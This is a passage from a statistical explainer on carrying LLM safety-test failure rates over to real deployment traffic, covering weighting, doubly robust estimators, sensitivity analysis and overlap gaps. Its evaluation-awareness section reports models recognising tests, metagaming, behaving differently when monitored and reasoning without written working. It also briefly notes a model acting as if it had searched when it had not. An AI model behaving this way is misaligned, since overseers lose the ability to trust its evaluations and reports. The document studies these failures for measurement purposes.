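The first fraction on the right is the odds that a prompt with covariates $x$ comes from the traffic. It is the inverse of the odds that the prompt comes from the evaluation set, which is why the weight is called an inverse-odds weight. The second fraction is the same for every prompt.

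The developer therefore pools the graded prompts with a sample of traffic, labels each prompt by its origin, and trains a classifier, called the participation model, to predict the label from the covariates. A graded prompt with a predicted probability $\hat p$ of coming from the evaluation set gets the weight $(1-\hat p)/\hat p$. Logistic regression is the common choice, but the *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* also describes researchers using penalised regressions and random forests.

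The classifier needs accurate probabilities more than accurate labels. Among prompts with a predicted 20% chance of coming from the evaluation set, about 20% should come from it. A classifier that told the two sources apart perfectly would give every graded prompt a weight of zero, because nothing in the evaluation set would resemble the traffic.

The pooled odds depend on how many prompts the developer happens to collect from each source. With 10,000 traffic prompts, the pool contains 9,500 ordinary prompts from traffic and 200 from the evaluation set, so their weight is 47.5 instead of 4.75. The other two weights also come out ten times too large, at 1.6 and 0.04. With 100,000 traffic prompts, all three would be a hundred times too large. Steingrimsson and colleagues prove the general result: the true odds are unknowable when somebody has collected the two samples separately, but the pooled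 odds differ from them only by a constant factor. Dividing by the sum of the weights removes that factor:

$$\hat\psi_w = \frac{\sum_{i:\,S_i=1} \hat w_i\,Y_i}{\sum_{i:\,S_i=1} \hat w_i}.$$

Normalising this way also keeps the estimate between 0% and 100%. Steingrimsson and colleagues' estimator divides by the number of target observations instead. This gives the same answer when the weights are exact, but badly fitted weights can push the estimate above 100%.

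Ling, Jreich and colleagues (2022), in *Transporting observational study results to a target population of interest*, followed the same steps with records of breast cancer patients. They pooled 752 patients on second-line treatment with 3,109 who were eligible for first-line treatment, fitted a logistic regression to predict which group a patient belonged to, and reweighted the 752 to resemble the 3,109. The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly patients on two drug combinations got worse or died, rose only from 1.11 to 1.12, while its 95% interval widened from 0.93–1.32 to 0.90–1.39.

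### When weighting and G-computation disagree

With three complete groups, the two methods compute the same sum. The 200 ordinary prompts make up 20% of the evaluation set and each have a weight of 0.95/0.20, so together they contribute 0.95 times their observed failure rate, as in G-computation. The methods agree whenever both models give each combination of covariates its own parameter.

The two estimates can differ once the models smooth across combinations of covariates. Suppose the developer codes ordinary, sensitive and adversarial prompts as 0, 1 and 2, and fits two logistic regressions with a single slope each, one for failure and one for membership of the evaluation set, with 10,000 traffic prompts in the pool. The outcome model now puts the failure rate on ordinary prompts at 0.42% instead of 0.50%, and G-computation gives a deployment rate of 0.52%. The participation model happens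 to fit better, and weighting still gives 0.59%. With other data, the outcome model could easily have fitted better. In this example the developer can tell which estimate to trust from the table of observed rates, but with dozens of covariates there is no such table.

Weighting relies only on observed responses, so it does not extrapolate as an outcome model can. However, a few prompts with very large weights can determine the result.

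### The doubly robust estimator

A doubly robust estimator uses both models. Its simplest form starts with the G-computation estimate and adds a correction:

$$\hat\psi_{DR} = \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,S_i=0}\hat m(X_i) \;+\; \frac{\sum_{i:\,S_i=1}\hat w_i\,\{Y_i - \hat m(X_i)\}}{\sum_{i:\,S_i=1}\hat w_i}.$$

The difference $Y_i - \hat m(X_i)$ is the outcome model's error on one graded prompt. The second term averages these errors, with weights that make the graded prompts resemble the traffic. If the outcome model predicts too many failures on the kinds of prompt that users send, the average is negative and lowers the estimate. Webster-Clark and colleagues call this method augmented inverse odds weighting. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to human ratings of language-model responses, for cases where the raters and conversations in a study differ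 from those in deployment.

The running example shows what happens when either model is wrong. Take an outcome model that has learned nothing and predicts 5.7% for every prompt, but use the correct weights. The model's errors are −5.2 points on ordinary prompts, −3.7 on sensitive ones and +4.3 on adversarial ones, so the correction is

$$0.95 \times (-5.2) + 0.048 \times (-3.7) + 0.002 \times 4.3 = -5.11 \text{ points},$$

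and $5.70 - 5.11 = 0.59\%$. Now take the correct outcome model, but set every weight to 1, as if the evaluation set were a random sample of traffic. The first term is already 0.59%. The predictions match the observed rate in each group, so the errors average zero under any weights that depend only on the group, and the correction changes nothing.

| Outcome model | Weights | Average prediction over traffic | Correction | Estimate |
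|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% for every prompt | Correct | 5.70% | −5.11 | 0.59% |
| Correct | All equal to 1 | 0.59% | 0 | 0.59% |
| 5.7% for every prompt | All equal to 1 | 5.70% | 0 | 5.70% |
| Single slope | Single slope | 0.52% | +0.07 | 0.59% |

When both models are useless, the estimator returns the crude rate. The last row uses the two single-slope regressions. Neither regression is exactly right, but the correction removes almost all of the outcome model's error.

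### Why two mediocre models can be enough

Chernozhukov, Newey and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Debiased Machine Learning for Covariate Shifts*, give an exact expression for the error that remains. G-computation is off by the average of $\hat m - m$ over the traffic, which equals the average of $w(\hat m - m)$ over the evaluation set. The correction subtracts the average of $\hat w(\hat m - m)$. With the weights scaled to average 1, this leaves

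$$\text{bias} = -E\big[\,(\hat w(X)-w(X))\,(\hat m(X)-m(X))\,\big|\,S=1\,\big].$$

The bias of the doubly robust estimate is a product of the two models' errors, so it disappears if either error is zero and is small if both are fairly small. If the outcome model puts the failure rate on ordinary prompts 20% too low and the participation model makes their weights 10% too large, the contribution of ordinary prompts to the estimate is 2% too high.

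This matters most for flexible machine-learning models, whose errors shrink slowly as the data grows. The sampling error of an average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so halving it takes four times as much data. Halving the error of a flexible model might take nearly 16 times as much. If G-computation relies on such a model alone, its confidence interval can narrow faster than its bias shrinks and end up excluding the true rate. The doubly robust estimator needs only the product of its two models' errors to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{N}$, which happens if each model needs slightly less than 16 times as much data to halve its error.

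The claim that "only one model has to be right" is therefore weaker than it sounds. If one model is correct, the estimate approaches the true rate as the samples grow. But Chernozhukov and colleagues' guarantee for the confidence interval assumes that both models converge on the truth, and Guerdan and colleagues also state their guarantee as a condition on the product of the two models' errors. None of these guarantees protects against error if conditional exchangeability fails, for example because a covariate is missing.

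Flexible models can also memorise the graded responses. If $\hat m$ reproduces every $Y_i$, every error is zero and so is the correction, even if the predictions for new prompts are poor. Cross-fitting prevents this. The developer divides the graded prompts into, say, five parts, fits both models on four of them, calculates the estimate with errors from the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been held out once. The final estimate is the average of the five.

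The 200 ordinary prompts are split into five parts of 40, and only one prompt produced a failure. When the part containing that failure is held out, the outcome model is fitted to 160 ordinary prompts with no failures, so it predicts 0%. The failure rate in the held-out part is 1 in 40, so the correction raises the estimate to 2.5%. In each of the other four rounds, the model predicts 1 in 160, or 0.625%, but the held-out part contains no failures, so the correction lowers the estimate to 0%. The five estimates average 0.5%, which matches the observed rate. Cross-fitting removes the bias from memorising, but the estimate still depends on a single failure.

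A doubly robust estimate can be negative. Suppose the outcome model predicts an average failure rate of 0.5% over the traffic and 0.7% over the reweighted graded prompts, and the graded prompts with appreciable weight contain no failures. The estimate is then 0.5% − 0.7% = −0.2%. Targeted maximum likelihood estimation avoids this by using the weights to adjust the outcome model's predictions before averaging them. Webster-Clark and colleagues list staying within such natural limits as its advantage over the simpler form. That is a good reason to prefer it when failure rates are close to zero.

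### Estimating the weights directly

Weights from a classifier are sensitive to small errors in $\hat p$ because $\hat p$ is in the denominator. If the classifier gives a prompt a 1% chance of coming from the evaluation set when the true figure is 2%, the prompt gets a weight of 99 instead of 49. The problem is worse with text because a classifier can find many small differences between handwritten prompts and real ones.

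Chernozhukov and colleagues avoid the division by searching for the weight function itself. They choose the function $a(x)$ that minimises

$$E[a(X)^2 \mid S=1] - 2\,E[a(X) \mid S=0].$$

The developer can estimate both terms from the two samples without knowing the true weights. The average of $a$ over the traffic equals the average of $w\,a$ over the evaluation set, so the expression equals $E[(a-w)^2 \mid S=1]$ minus a constant and is smallest when $a = w$. For ordinary prompts in the worked example, the developer minimises $0.20\,a^2 - 2 \times 0.95\,a$, which gives $a = 4.75$.

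This method is called Riesz regression, after the theorem that guarantees such a weight function exists. The developer can use any model that can minimise the expression, including a neural network, with a penalty to discourage extreme weights. Guerdan and colleagues applied the method to conversations by converting each exchange into a list of 15 numbers. In their tests, it gave better estimates than fitting the components of the weight separately.

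### How the estimators compare in practice

Morrison and colleagues simulated the effect of misspecifying each model. They estimated a prediction model's Brier score in a target population, using outcomes only from the source population. They misspecified each logistic regression by leaving out its squared terms. In the table, bias is relative to the true score, and spread is the standard deviation of the estimates relative to that of correctly specified G-computation.

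| Estimator | Misspecified model | Bias | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | – | −12% | 0.88 |
| Weighting | None | 0.1% | 1.11 |
| Weighting | Participation | −2.9% | 1.03 |
| G-computation | None | 0.1% | 1.00 |
| G-computation | Outcome | −9.4% | 0.81 |
| Doubly robust | None | 0.0% | 1.05 |
| Doubly robust | Participation | 0.1% | 1.01 |
| Doubly robust | Outcome | −0.2% | 1.05 |
| Doubly robust | Both | −6.4% | 0.93 |
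| Doubly robust | Flexible curves for both | −1.1% | 1.17 |

The doubly robust estimator stayed within 0.2% of the truth when one model was wrong, and was about 5% less precise than G-computation when both were correct. When both were wrong, it had more than twice the bias of the misspecified weighting estimator, so combining two poor models can be worse than using the less harmful one alone. Using flexible curves, so that the researchers didn't have to guess the squared terms, removed most of the bias but gave the widest spread. The misspecified G-computation estimator had the smallest spread, so a narrow interval is not evidence that the model is right.

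In their lung-cancer application, the trial participants differed markedly from the national population eligible for screening. Among participants, 6.3% had not finished high school, compared with 36.2% nationally, and 4.1% had a history of cancer, compared with 22.3%. The estimated Brier score was 0.049 with the doubly robust estimator (standard error 0.0067), 0.049 with G-computation (0.0049) and 0.052 with weighting (0.0075). This close agreement suggests that neither fitted model was badly wrong, but it is not evidence for conditional exchangeability, which all three methods assume.

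The national survey had not recorded who later developed cancer, so Morrison and colleagues ran a separate check in which they knew the answer. They repeatedly split the trial's own participants into artificial source and target groups with different characteristics, and estimated the Brier score of a model that predicted a positive scan. Over 1,000 splits, the unadjusted estimate was 11% too high on average, while each of the three corrected estimates came within 1%.

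### When only usage shares are public

An outside evaluator rarely has a sample of a company's traffic, but may have access to published figures, such as the share of prompts in each language or on each topic. For a single covariate, such shares are enough to calculate the weights. For example, an evaluator who can sort their graded prompts into ordinary, sensitive and adversarial ones needs only the share of traffic in each category to get the weights of 4.75, 0.16 and 0.004.

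Several covariates with separately published shares need another method, and the usual one is calibration weighting. In its most common form, entropy balancing, the evaluator looks for the weights closest to equal that make the graded prompts reproduce every published figure. If $\Phi(x)$ lists the characteristics with published averages, the weights have the form

$$w_i \propto \exp\{\lambda^\top \Phi(x_i)\},$$

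and the evaluator adjusts the numbers in $\lambda$ until the weighted averages match.

Matching the share of each characteristic separately does not ensure that the shares of their combinations match. Suppose an evaluation set contains ordinary and sensitive prompts, in English and in other languages, with equal numbers of each combination. The model fails on 0.5% of ordinary prompts in any language, 2% of sensitive prompts in English and 10% of sensitive prompts in other languages. The company reports that 10% of its traffic is sensitive and 20% is not in English. Entropy balancing treats the two characteristics as unrelated, so it puts 2% of traffic in the sensitive, non-English group and gives a failure rate of 0.81%. If that group really makes up 8% of traffic, the rate is 1.29%, even though both published shares are the same.

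*Estimating Model Performance on External Samples from Their Limited Statistical Characteristics* (El-Hay and Yanover, 2022) measured this effect in simulated medical data. A model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random patient who has the outcome above one who doesn't, fell from about 0.84 in its own population to 0.73 in another. Reweighting to the other population's summary figures predicted the lower value with an average error of 0.011 when the correlations between characteristics were nearly the same in both populations, and 0.043 when they differed strongly. These summary figures described patients with and without the outcome separately. A safety evaluator lacks comparable figures for a chatbot, which would already reveal its failure rate.

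Sheng, Sun and Huang (2026) explain in *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* that entropy balancing is consistent if either the failure rate or the logarithm of the density ratio is a linear function of the matched characteristics. The language example meets neither condition, because being sensitive and being in another language have a greater combined effect than the sum of their separate effects.

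Sheng and colleagues' new method lets the evaluator choose the form of the density ratio, including combinations of characteristics, and fits it to the published averages while allowing for their sampling error. In a simulation with a yes-or-no outcome, a strong interaction and 1,000 people in each sample, the unadjusted estimate was 5.2 percentage points too low and entropy balancing was 1.9 points too low. Given the correct form of the density ratio, the new method had almost no bias, and its 95% intervals contained the true value 95% of the time, compared with 76% for entropy balancing. With a wrong form, it was about as biased as entropy balancing.

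They also tried the method on real records, using 3,140 higher-income breast cancer patients to predict mortality among 1,395 lower-income ones. Entropy balancing moved the estimates towards the observed mortality but left a gap. The new method, with an interaction between tumour size and age, came close, and its 95% intervals contained the observed figures. The researchers chose that interaction from three candidates because a statistical test rejected the other two. The test checks whether the fitted density ratio also reproduces published figures beyond those needed to fit it, and here there was only one extra figure.

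Fitting an interaction requires an extra published figure. In the language example, the two shares are enough to fit only one effect for sensitive prompts and one for language, so the new method could not detect the interaction either. If the company also published the share of traffic that is both sensitive and not in English, the evaluator could work out the size of all four groups and would not need to model the density ratio.

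## Which characteristics must be measured for the transfer to hold?

Standardisation, weighting and doubly robust estimators all assume that, among prompts with the same recorded covariates, the model fails equally often in testing and in use (conditional exchangeability). If the developer has left out a characteristic needed for this assumption to hold, all three methods give the same wrong answer, and grading more prompts only narrows the interval around it.

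A characteristic needs to be measured only if it affects the failure rate and its distribution differs between evaluation and deployment prompts that have the same recorded covariates.

Webster-Clark and colleagues point out that adjusting for unnecessary variables can make the estimate noisier. When they carried over a difference in mortality between two breast cancer treatments, they still adjusted for every variable that was associated with mortality and present in both datasets, accepting that some combinations of characteristics might then be rare or missing in the trial.

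A developer usually needs to measure more characteristics than a trial's investigators do. A trait that adds two percentage points to the risk of death under both treatments doesn't affect the difference between them, which is what the trial estimates. The developer is estimating a single failure rate, so the effect of such a trait doesn't cancel out.

### A hidden failure modifier

The developer in the worked example recorded only the kind of prompt. Suppose the model also fails more often in long conversations, which are rarer in the test than in real use.

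| Ordinary prompts | Failure rate | Share of test prompts | Share of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| In long conversations | 4.1% | 10% | 40% |
| In short conversations | 0.1% | 90% | 60% |

The failure rate on ordinary test prompts is $0.10 \times 4.1\% + 0.90 \times 0.1\% = 0.50\%$, as the developer observed. On ordinary prompts in the traffic it is $0.40 \times 4.1\% + 0.60 \times 0.1\% = 1.70\%$. If the rates on sensitive and adversarial prompts carry over correctly, the true deployment rate is

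$$0.95 \times 1.70\% + 0.048 \times 2\% + 0.002 \times 10\% = 1.73\%.$$

The corrected estimate was 0.59%. A million user prompts would therefore produce about 17,300 failures, not the 5,900 that the developer forecast.

Asiaee, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift*, give a formula for this kind of bias. If $U$ is the hidden characteristic and the average outcome changes by $\beta(x)$ for each unit of $U$, the average outcome among people with covariates $x$ differs between the two populations by

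$$\Delta(x) = \beta(x)\,\big(E[U \mid X=x, S=0] - E[U \mid X=x, S=1]\big).$$

For ordinary prompts, $U$ is 1 in a long conversation and 0 in a short one. Long conversations have a failure rate 4 percentage points higher because of their length, and they are 30 points more common in the traffic than in the evaluation, so $\Delta = 4.0 \times 0.30 = 1.2$ points. Ordinary prompts make up 95% of the traffic, so the total bias is $0.95 \times 1.2 = 1.14$ points, which is the whole gap between 0.59% and 1.73%.

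The developer could not have found this in the recorded data. Of the 200 ordinary prompts, 20 would be in long conversations, with 0.82 expected failures, and 180 in short ones, with 0.18. The total is one expected failure, which matches the number the developer observed.

Recording conversation length removes the bias, but only 20 of the graded prompts are long conversations, and they must represent 38% of all traffic. The new estimate is 2.0% if the single failure occurred in a long conversation and 0.4% if it occurred in a short one. There is a 43% chance that 20 long conversations would produce no failure. The developer therefore has to grade more long conversations as well as record length.

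### What to record

A language model's response depends only on its input, apart from the randomness of sampling. The input is everything the model receives, including the system prompt, the earlier turns, the results of any tool calls and the user's latest message. In this respect, models are easier to study than patients, whose responses to a drug depend on genes, habits and other traits that researchers may not have recorded.

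If $X$ were the entire input, conditional exchangeability would hold, provided that the developer tested the same system it later released and used the same grader. But almost no real prompt would have an exact match in the evaluation set, so overlap would fail. Any usable $X$ is therefore a summary of the input, and a hidden failure modifier is a characteristic that affects the failure rate but is missing from that summary.

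Conversation length and who writes the prompts can both greatly affect a model's failure rate. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a randomised trial of language models as medical assistants. The models identified the right condition 95% of the time when given complete descriptions written by doctors. Accuracy fell to 83% with single messages written by patients, and to 64% in conversations of several turns. Standardising the doctors' prompts by medical topic would not have predicted either drop.

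Tool access determines whether some failures can happen. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, which a model without a browser cannot do. Tools also fail in real use, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* notes that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour. A test in which every tool works may therefore underestimate the failure rate in deployment.

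System prompts must be recorded because they can change while a model is in use, as OpenAI's did during the deployments in that study. A prompt's language is easy to detect, but its effect may depend on the topic, as in the earlier example of sensitive prompts in other languages.

User intent is the hardest characteristic to record. If a pharmacist and a poisoner send identical text in identical contexts, the model is equally likely to fail with both. Intent matters because it changes what users send, and a summary of the input can miss those changes. The poisoner may rephrase a refused request five times or invent a profession, but a label such as "question about medication" would fit both the poisoner's conversation and the pharmacist's.

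Overly coarse categories also hide failure modifiers. In Webster-Clark and colleagues' breast cancer data, the status of HER2, a protein that affects how the disease behaves, was unknown for 53% of trial patients but only 10% of patients in the target registry. They merged "unknown" with "negative" in both datasets. The merged category could therefore contain a different share of HER2-positive patients in each dataset, which weighting on that category could not correct. A developer who records only whether a conversation has more than ten turns risks the same problem if the long conversations in the test have 12 turns and those in deployment have 60.

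The quality of the records can matter more than the choice of estimator. *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (Yang, Gamalo and Fu, 2025) describes a project that tried to reproduce 32 randomised trials from insurance claims. Reproduced and original results had a correlation of 0.93 for the 16 trials that the claims data could closely imitate, and 0.53 for the 16 in which some element was missing. The researchers made this split after seeing the results, and the project did not carry results over to a new population, so the comparison is only indirect evidence here.

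### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness violates conditional exchangeability if a model recognises features that test prompts have and real prompts lack, and behaves differently because of them.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* measured how recognisable tests are to GPT-5.2. The researchers collected its responses in real conversations and in six groups of traditional evaluations, covering deception, cheating on tasks, programming, mathematics and other questions. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 read each complete exchange and judged whether it came from a test. Other monitors checked the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test and for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how someone will oversee or score the response.

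| | Traditional evaluations | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the exchange a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The detector relied largely on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file called solution.py. Its false alarms in real traffic mostly involved users informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

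A detector told to look for tests measures what GPT-5.2 can recognise, not what it notices while answering. The monitors of its reasoning come closer to measuring the latter, and their much lower rates suggest that the model often ignores the cues or doesn't write about them. Recognition breaks exchangeability only if it changes the response. There is some evidence that it does, because awareness and metagaming appeared to affect the model's decisions more often in the alignment tests than in replays of real conversations. The six groups did not include OpenAI's challenging prompts, which come from real conversations and probably look less like tests.

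*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. Models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. GPT-6 Astra also solved problems that would take a strong mathematics-competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. For earlier models the limit was about six minutes. A monitor that reads written reasoning can't detect awareness that a model never writes down, so low rates of stated awareness will become less reassuring as models get better at reasoning without writing it down.

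Conditional exchangeability fails if $X$ leaves out the cues that mark a prompt as a test, but overlap fails if $X$ includes them, because the cues appear in nearly all test prompts and almost no real ones. With the detector's figures, at most 11 of every 1,000 evaluation prompts would look like real use, and those 11 would have to represent 94.6% of the traffic. The effective sample size would be about 12. In the evaluations where the detector labelled every exchange a test, no prompts would be left to represent ordinary traffic.

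No choice of weights or outcome model resolves this, so the developer has to change the prompts. In replays of real conversations, all three measures of awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real traffic.

The direction of the bias is also uncertain. The usual worry is that a model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, which would make the corrected rate too low. But a model might comply with a harmful request because it classifies the scenario as an exercise, which would make the corrected rate too high.

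### From graded failures to harm

A corrected rate predicts a grader's verdicts. Whether a failure harms anyone also depends on what the user does next.

In the medical trial that Raman and colleagues reanalysed, people who consulted a model identified the right condition only 34% of the time, no better than people without one. Raman and colleagues attribute the fall from 95% to 64% to *task assumptions*, which concern whether test conversations resemble real ones, and the remaining 30 points to *outcome assumptions*, chiefly that a user will adopt the model's answer.

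A developer can test task assumptions by comparing conversations. Testing outcome assumptions requires data on what users decided or what happened to them, which better prompts can't supply. The split between 12 points for authorship and 19 for multiple turns is approximate. It might have been different if the researchers had taken the two steps in the opposite order, and they do not expect the figures to apply to other settings.

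Grades can also measure the wrong thing. Raman and colleagues cite a study in which health workers viewed notes written with a model's help favourably, but became no better at deciding which patients needed tests for conditions such as malaria.

The same gap exists for safety failures. A response that explains how to pick a lock counts as a failure under some policies but may lead to no burglary, while a response that gives the wrong dose of a medicine in answer to an everyday question may hurt someone. To forecast harm, the developer would have to multiply the rate of each type of failure by the chance that it leads to harm, which probably differs between ordinary and adversarial prompts.

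### Sensitivity analysis

A developer who cannot verify conditional exchangeability can calculate how much the answer would change if it failed by a given amount. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, do this with a single number, $\eta$. For a yes-or-no outcome, their method multiplies the odds of failure at every value of $X$ by $e^\eta$, which turns a tested failure rate $m(x)$ into

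$$m_\eta(x) = \frac{e^\eta\,m(x)}{1 + m(x)\,(e^\eta - 1)}.$$

Averaging $m_\eta(x)$ over the traffic gives the deployment rate for that $\eta$. Conditional exchangeability corresponds to $\eta = 0$, and positive values mean the model fails more often in use than in testing. The formula gives the following rates for the three kinds of prompt.

| Odds of failure in deployment, relative to the test ($e^\eta$) | Deployment failure rate |
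|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30% |
| 1 | 0.59% |
| 2 | 1.17% |
| 3 | 1.74% |
| 5 | 2.84% |

A factor of 3 gives a result very close to the 1.73% that the hidden effect of conversation length produced, although length affected only the ordinary prompts.

The data cannot determine $\eta$, so the developer needs another way to choose a range. Steingrimsson and colleagues suggest starting from plausible values for the overall rate in the target population. If earlier models failed on between 0.5% and 2% of real prompts, the developer would consider factors from about 0.85 to 3.5. The developer can also work backwards from a decision. If they would postpone the release at a failure rate above 1%, the decision changes once the odds of failure are about 1.7 times as high in deployment as in the test. They would find it hard to rule out a difference that large with one failure among the 200 ordinary prompts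 and no record of conversation length.

In this analysis, a correct participation model no longer compensates for a wrong outcome model in the standard form of the doubly robust estimator for yes-or-no outcomes, because $\eta$ enters both terms of the estimator through the outcome model. Steingrimsson and colleagues give another version that restores this protection by modelling directly how selection depends on the outcome.

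Multiplying the odds by one factor assumes that every kind of prompt is affected in the same direction. Asiaee and colleagues allow the direction to vary. They assume only that, for people with the same covariates, each outcome is between $1/\Lambda$ and $\Lambda$ times as likely in the target population as in the trial, and they derive the narrowest interval that must contain the true treatment effect. If the same assumption is applied to a single failure rate and failures are rare, the limits are the corrected rate divided by $\Lambda$ and multiplied by $\Lambda$.

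With $\Lambda = 2$, the worked example gives an interval from 0.30% to 1.18%, which excludes the true failure rate of 1.73%. Conversation length made failures on ordinary prompts 3.4 times as likely in the traffic as in the test, and with $\Lambda = 3.4$ the interval runs from 0.17% to 2.0%, which includes the true rate. The method also works for severity scores. The developer finds the worst case by sorting the graded responses by severity and moving as much weight as $\Lambda$ permits towards the most severe ones.

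Neither method includes sampling error unless the developer adds it, for example by bootstrapping the limits. Neither specifies how large a violation the developer should consider.

### How large hidden differences tend to be

Social scientists have better evidence on this question than AI developers, because many laboratories have repeated the same experiments in different places. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler's *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) analysed 680 such studies from 65 sites. For each study, the researchers could use one site's data to predict the result at another and compare the prediction with the actual result. Even after adjustment for measured covariates, the confidence intervals contained the true result less often than they should have.

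However, the unmeasured difference between sites was often no larger than the measured one. This pattern appeared only when both differences were standardised, and it may not hold in other data, but it gives an analyst some basis for choosing a limit.

Yang and colleagues used the effect of adjusting for measured covariates as a rough benchmark for the effect of unmeasured ones in an HIV trial. In the trial, combination therapy increased two-year survival without disease progression or similar events by 13 percentage points. When other researchers transported the result to American patients at an early stage of infection, the estimated increase fell to 10 points, so the measured covariates had changed the estimate by 3 points. If unmeasured covariates could change it by up to 3 more points in either direction, the benefit would be between 7 and 13 points.

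This benchmark is much less useful for an evaluation set full of difficult prompts. In the worked example, correcting for the kind of prompt changed the failure rate by 5.1 points, from 5.7% to 0.59%. With an unmeasured difference of the same size, the deployment rate could be anywhere from zero to 5.7%, a range that is of almost no use to the developer. The actual unmeasured difference was 1.14 points. The range would be narrower for a test set whose measured characteristics were already close to those of the traffic.

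There is also reason to doubt that the pattern holds for safety evaluations. Developers choose prompts because earlier models failed on them, which can make the hidden difference large, whereas the laboratories presumably did not recruit participants because they expected unusual results from them.

### Checking the rate against real outcomes

The most direct test of conditional exchangeability is to compare the corrected rate with outcomes in the target population. Medical researchers seldom make this comparison. Manke-Reimers, Brugger and colleagues (2025), in *When, why and how are estimated effects transported between populations?*, found 11 studies with complete data on the target population. Six compared the transported effect with the effect in that population, and only one checked whether expected values matched observed values. Sheng and colleagues' comparison of transported and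 observed breast cancer mortality is therefore unusual.

Some checks that look similar test something else. Webster-Clark and colleagues estimated six-year mortality under two chemotherapy regimens for patients in a national cancer registry.

| Six-year mortality | Paclitaxel | Doxorubicin with cyclophosphamide |
|---|---|---|
| In the trial | 7.3% | 5.9% |
| Transported by weighting | 7.2% | 4.7% |
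| Transported by outcome model | 7.8% | 5.3% |

Before applying the outcome model to the registry, the researchers compared its predicted deaths with the observed ones only among the trial's own participants. That comparison can show whether the model fits the trial, but it gives no evidence that registry patients with the same covariates die at the same rate. Their rates could differ because the two groups were diagnosed about a decade or more apart. The developer's equivalent check would use held-out evaluation prompts, and it would not have revealed the effect of conversation length.

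AI developers can run a better check, because they can grade a small random sample of traffic. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) designed an audit of this type for cheap automated graders. They fitted a function that predicts an expensive grade from the cheap grader's score, using responses from one version of an AI system. They then obtained a small sample of expensive grades for each other version and tested whether the function's prediction errors averaged zero.

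On 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, the function worked well for three other versions. It failed for a deliberately unhelpful one, whose actual grades averaged 0.31 lower than predicted. After such a failure, Landesberg and Narayan either refit the function with new grades or decline to report an absolute score. GPT-5 supplied the grades that the function was meant to predict, so the experiment did not test whether the predictions matched human judgement. It also varied the system that wrote the responses but not the users' prompts, although Landesberg and Narayan propose the same audit for new time periods and groups of users.

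For a failure rate, the developer grades the model's responses to randomly chosen traffic prompts and averages $Y - \hat m(X)$, the difference between each outcome and its predicted probability. In the example with hidden conversation length, this average should be about 1.14 percentage points. A sample of 500 prompts would contain about three failures if the corrected estimate of 0.59% were right, and about nine at the true rate of 1.73%. The probability of seven or more failures is 3% at the corrected rate and 76% at the true rate.

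A large average error can mean that conditional exchangeability has failed or that the outcome model is imprecise, as it is here with one failure among the ordinary prompts. In either case the developer should not rely on the corrected rate. A small average error is weaker evidence when failures are rare, because the sample may contain no failures even if the corrected rate is inaccurate.

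## How does overlap fail, and how can one tell?

Overlap fails when the evaluation set lacks a kind of prompt that users send. The usual calculations still return a failure rate and a confidence interval without reporting an error, and most of the usual checks give nearly the same results as they would if overlap held.

### Structural gaps, chance gaps and near-gaps

A structural gap is a kind of prompt that the evaluation could never have contained. Entry rules create such gaps in medical trials. *Synthesis estimators for transportability with positivity violations by a continuous covariate* (Zivich, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of HIV trials that admit only people whose count of CD4 immune cells is above or below a set limit. Such a trial has no outcomes for people on the other side of the limit, however many patients it recruits. A safety evaluation has a structural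 gap if its test software gives the model no tools but users can switch tools on.

A chance gap is a kind of prompt that the evaluation could have contained but happens not to. Suppose a developer's prompt generator produces one Swahili prompt per thousand on average. An evaluation set of 1,000 prompts then has a 37% chance of containing none, and a set of 5,000 has less than a 1% chance. Grading more prompts from the same source will eventually close a chance gap, but not a structural one.

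In a near-gap, a few graded prompts with huge weights represent a large part of the traffic. *Transporting treatment effects by calibrating large-scale observational outcomes* (Li, 2026) shows how unstable estimates can become when data are patchy. It uses 611 field experiments on whether planting soybeans one year raises maize yields the next. The target was a large area of the American Midwest, but the data included no experiments from Indiana or Michigan. Li drew a random tenth of the data 100 times and applied a doubly robust estimator to each sample. The estimates ranged over several orders of magnitude, and the 95% intervals were 269 units wide on average, for an effect of about 0.9 units.

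### What the estimators return when 10% of traffic is missing

Suppose 10% of the developer's traffic is now agentic tool use, in which the model calls tools to do tasks such as editing files or browsing the web. The evaluation set contains no such prompts. The other shares of traffic shrink in proportion, to 85.5% ordinary, 4.32% sensitive and 0.18% adversarial.

The true weights become 4.275, 0.144 and 0.0036, each 90% of its earlier value. Dividing by the sum of the weights removes that common factor, so the estimated failure rate is still 0.59% and the effective sample size is still 221. The 0.59% is now the failure rate on only the 90% of traffic that the test covers. If the model fails on 5% of agentic prompts, the true failure rate in deployment is $0.9 \times 0.59\% + 0.1 \times 5\% = 1.03\%$.

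The weights reveal the gap only before the developer normalises them. Their average over the evaluation set is

$$E[w(X) \mid S=1] = \sum_{x:\,P(X=x \mid S=1)>0} P(X=x \mid S=0),$$

which is the share of traffic belonging to kinds that the evaluation contains. Here it is 0.9. A developer who gets the weights from a classifier first has to restore their scale, by multiplying the pooled odds by the ratio of graded prompts to traffic prompts.

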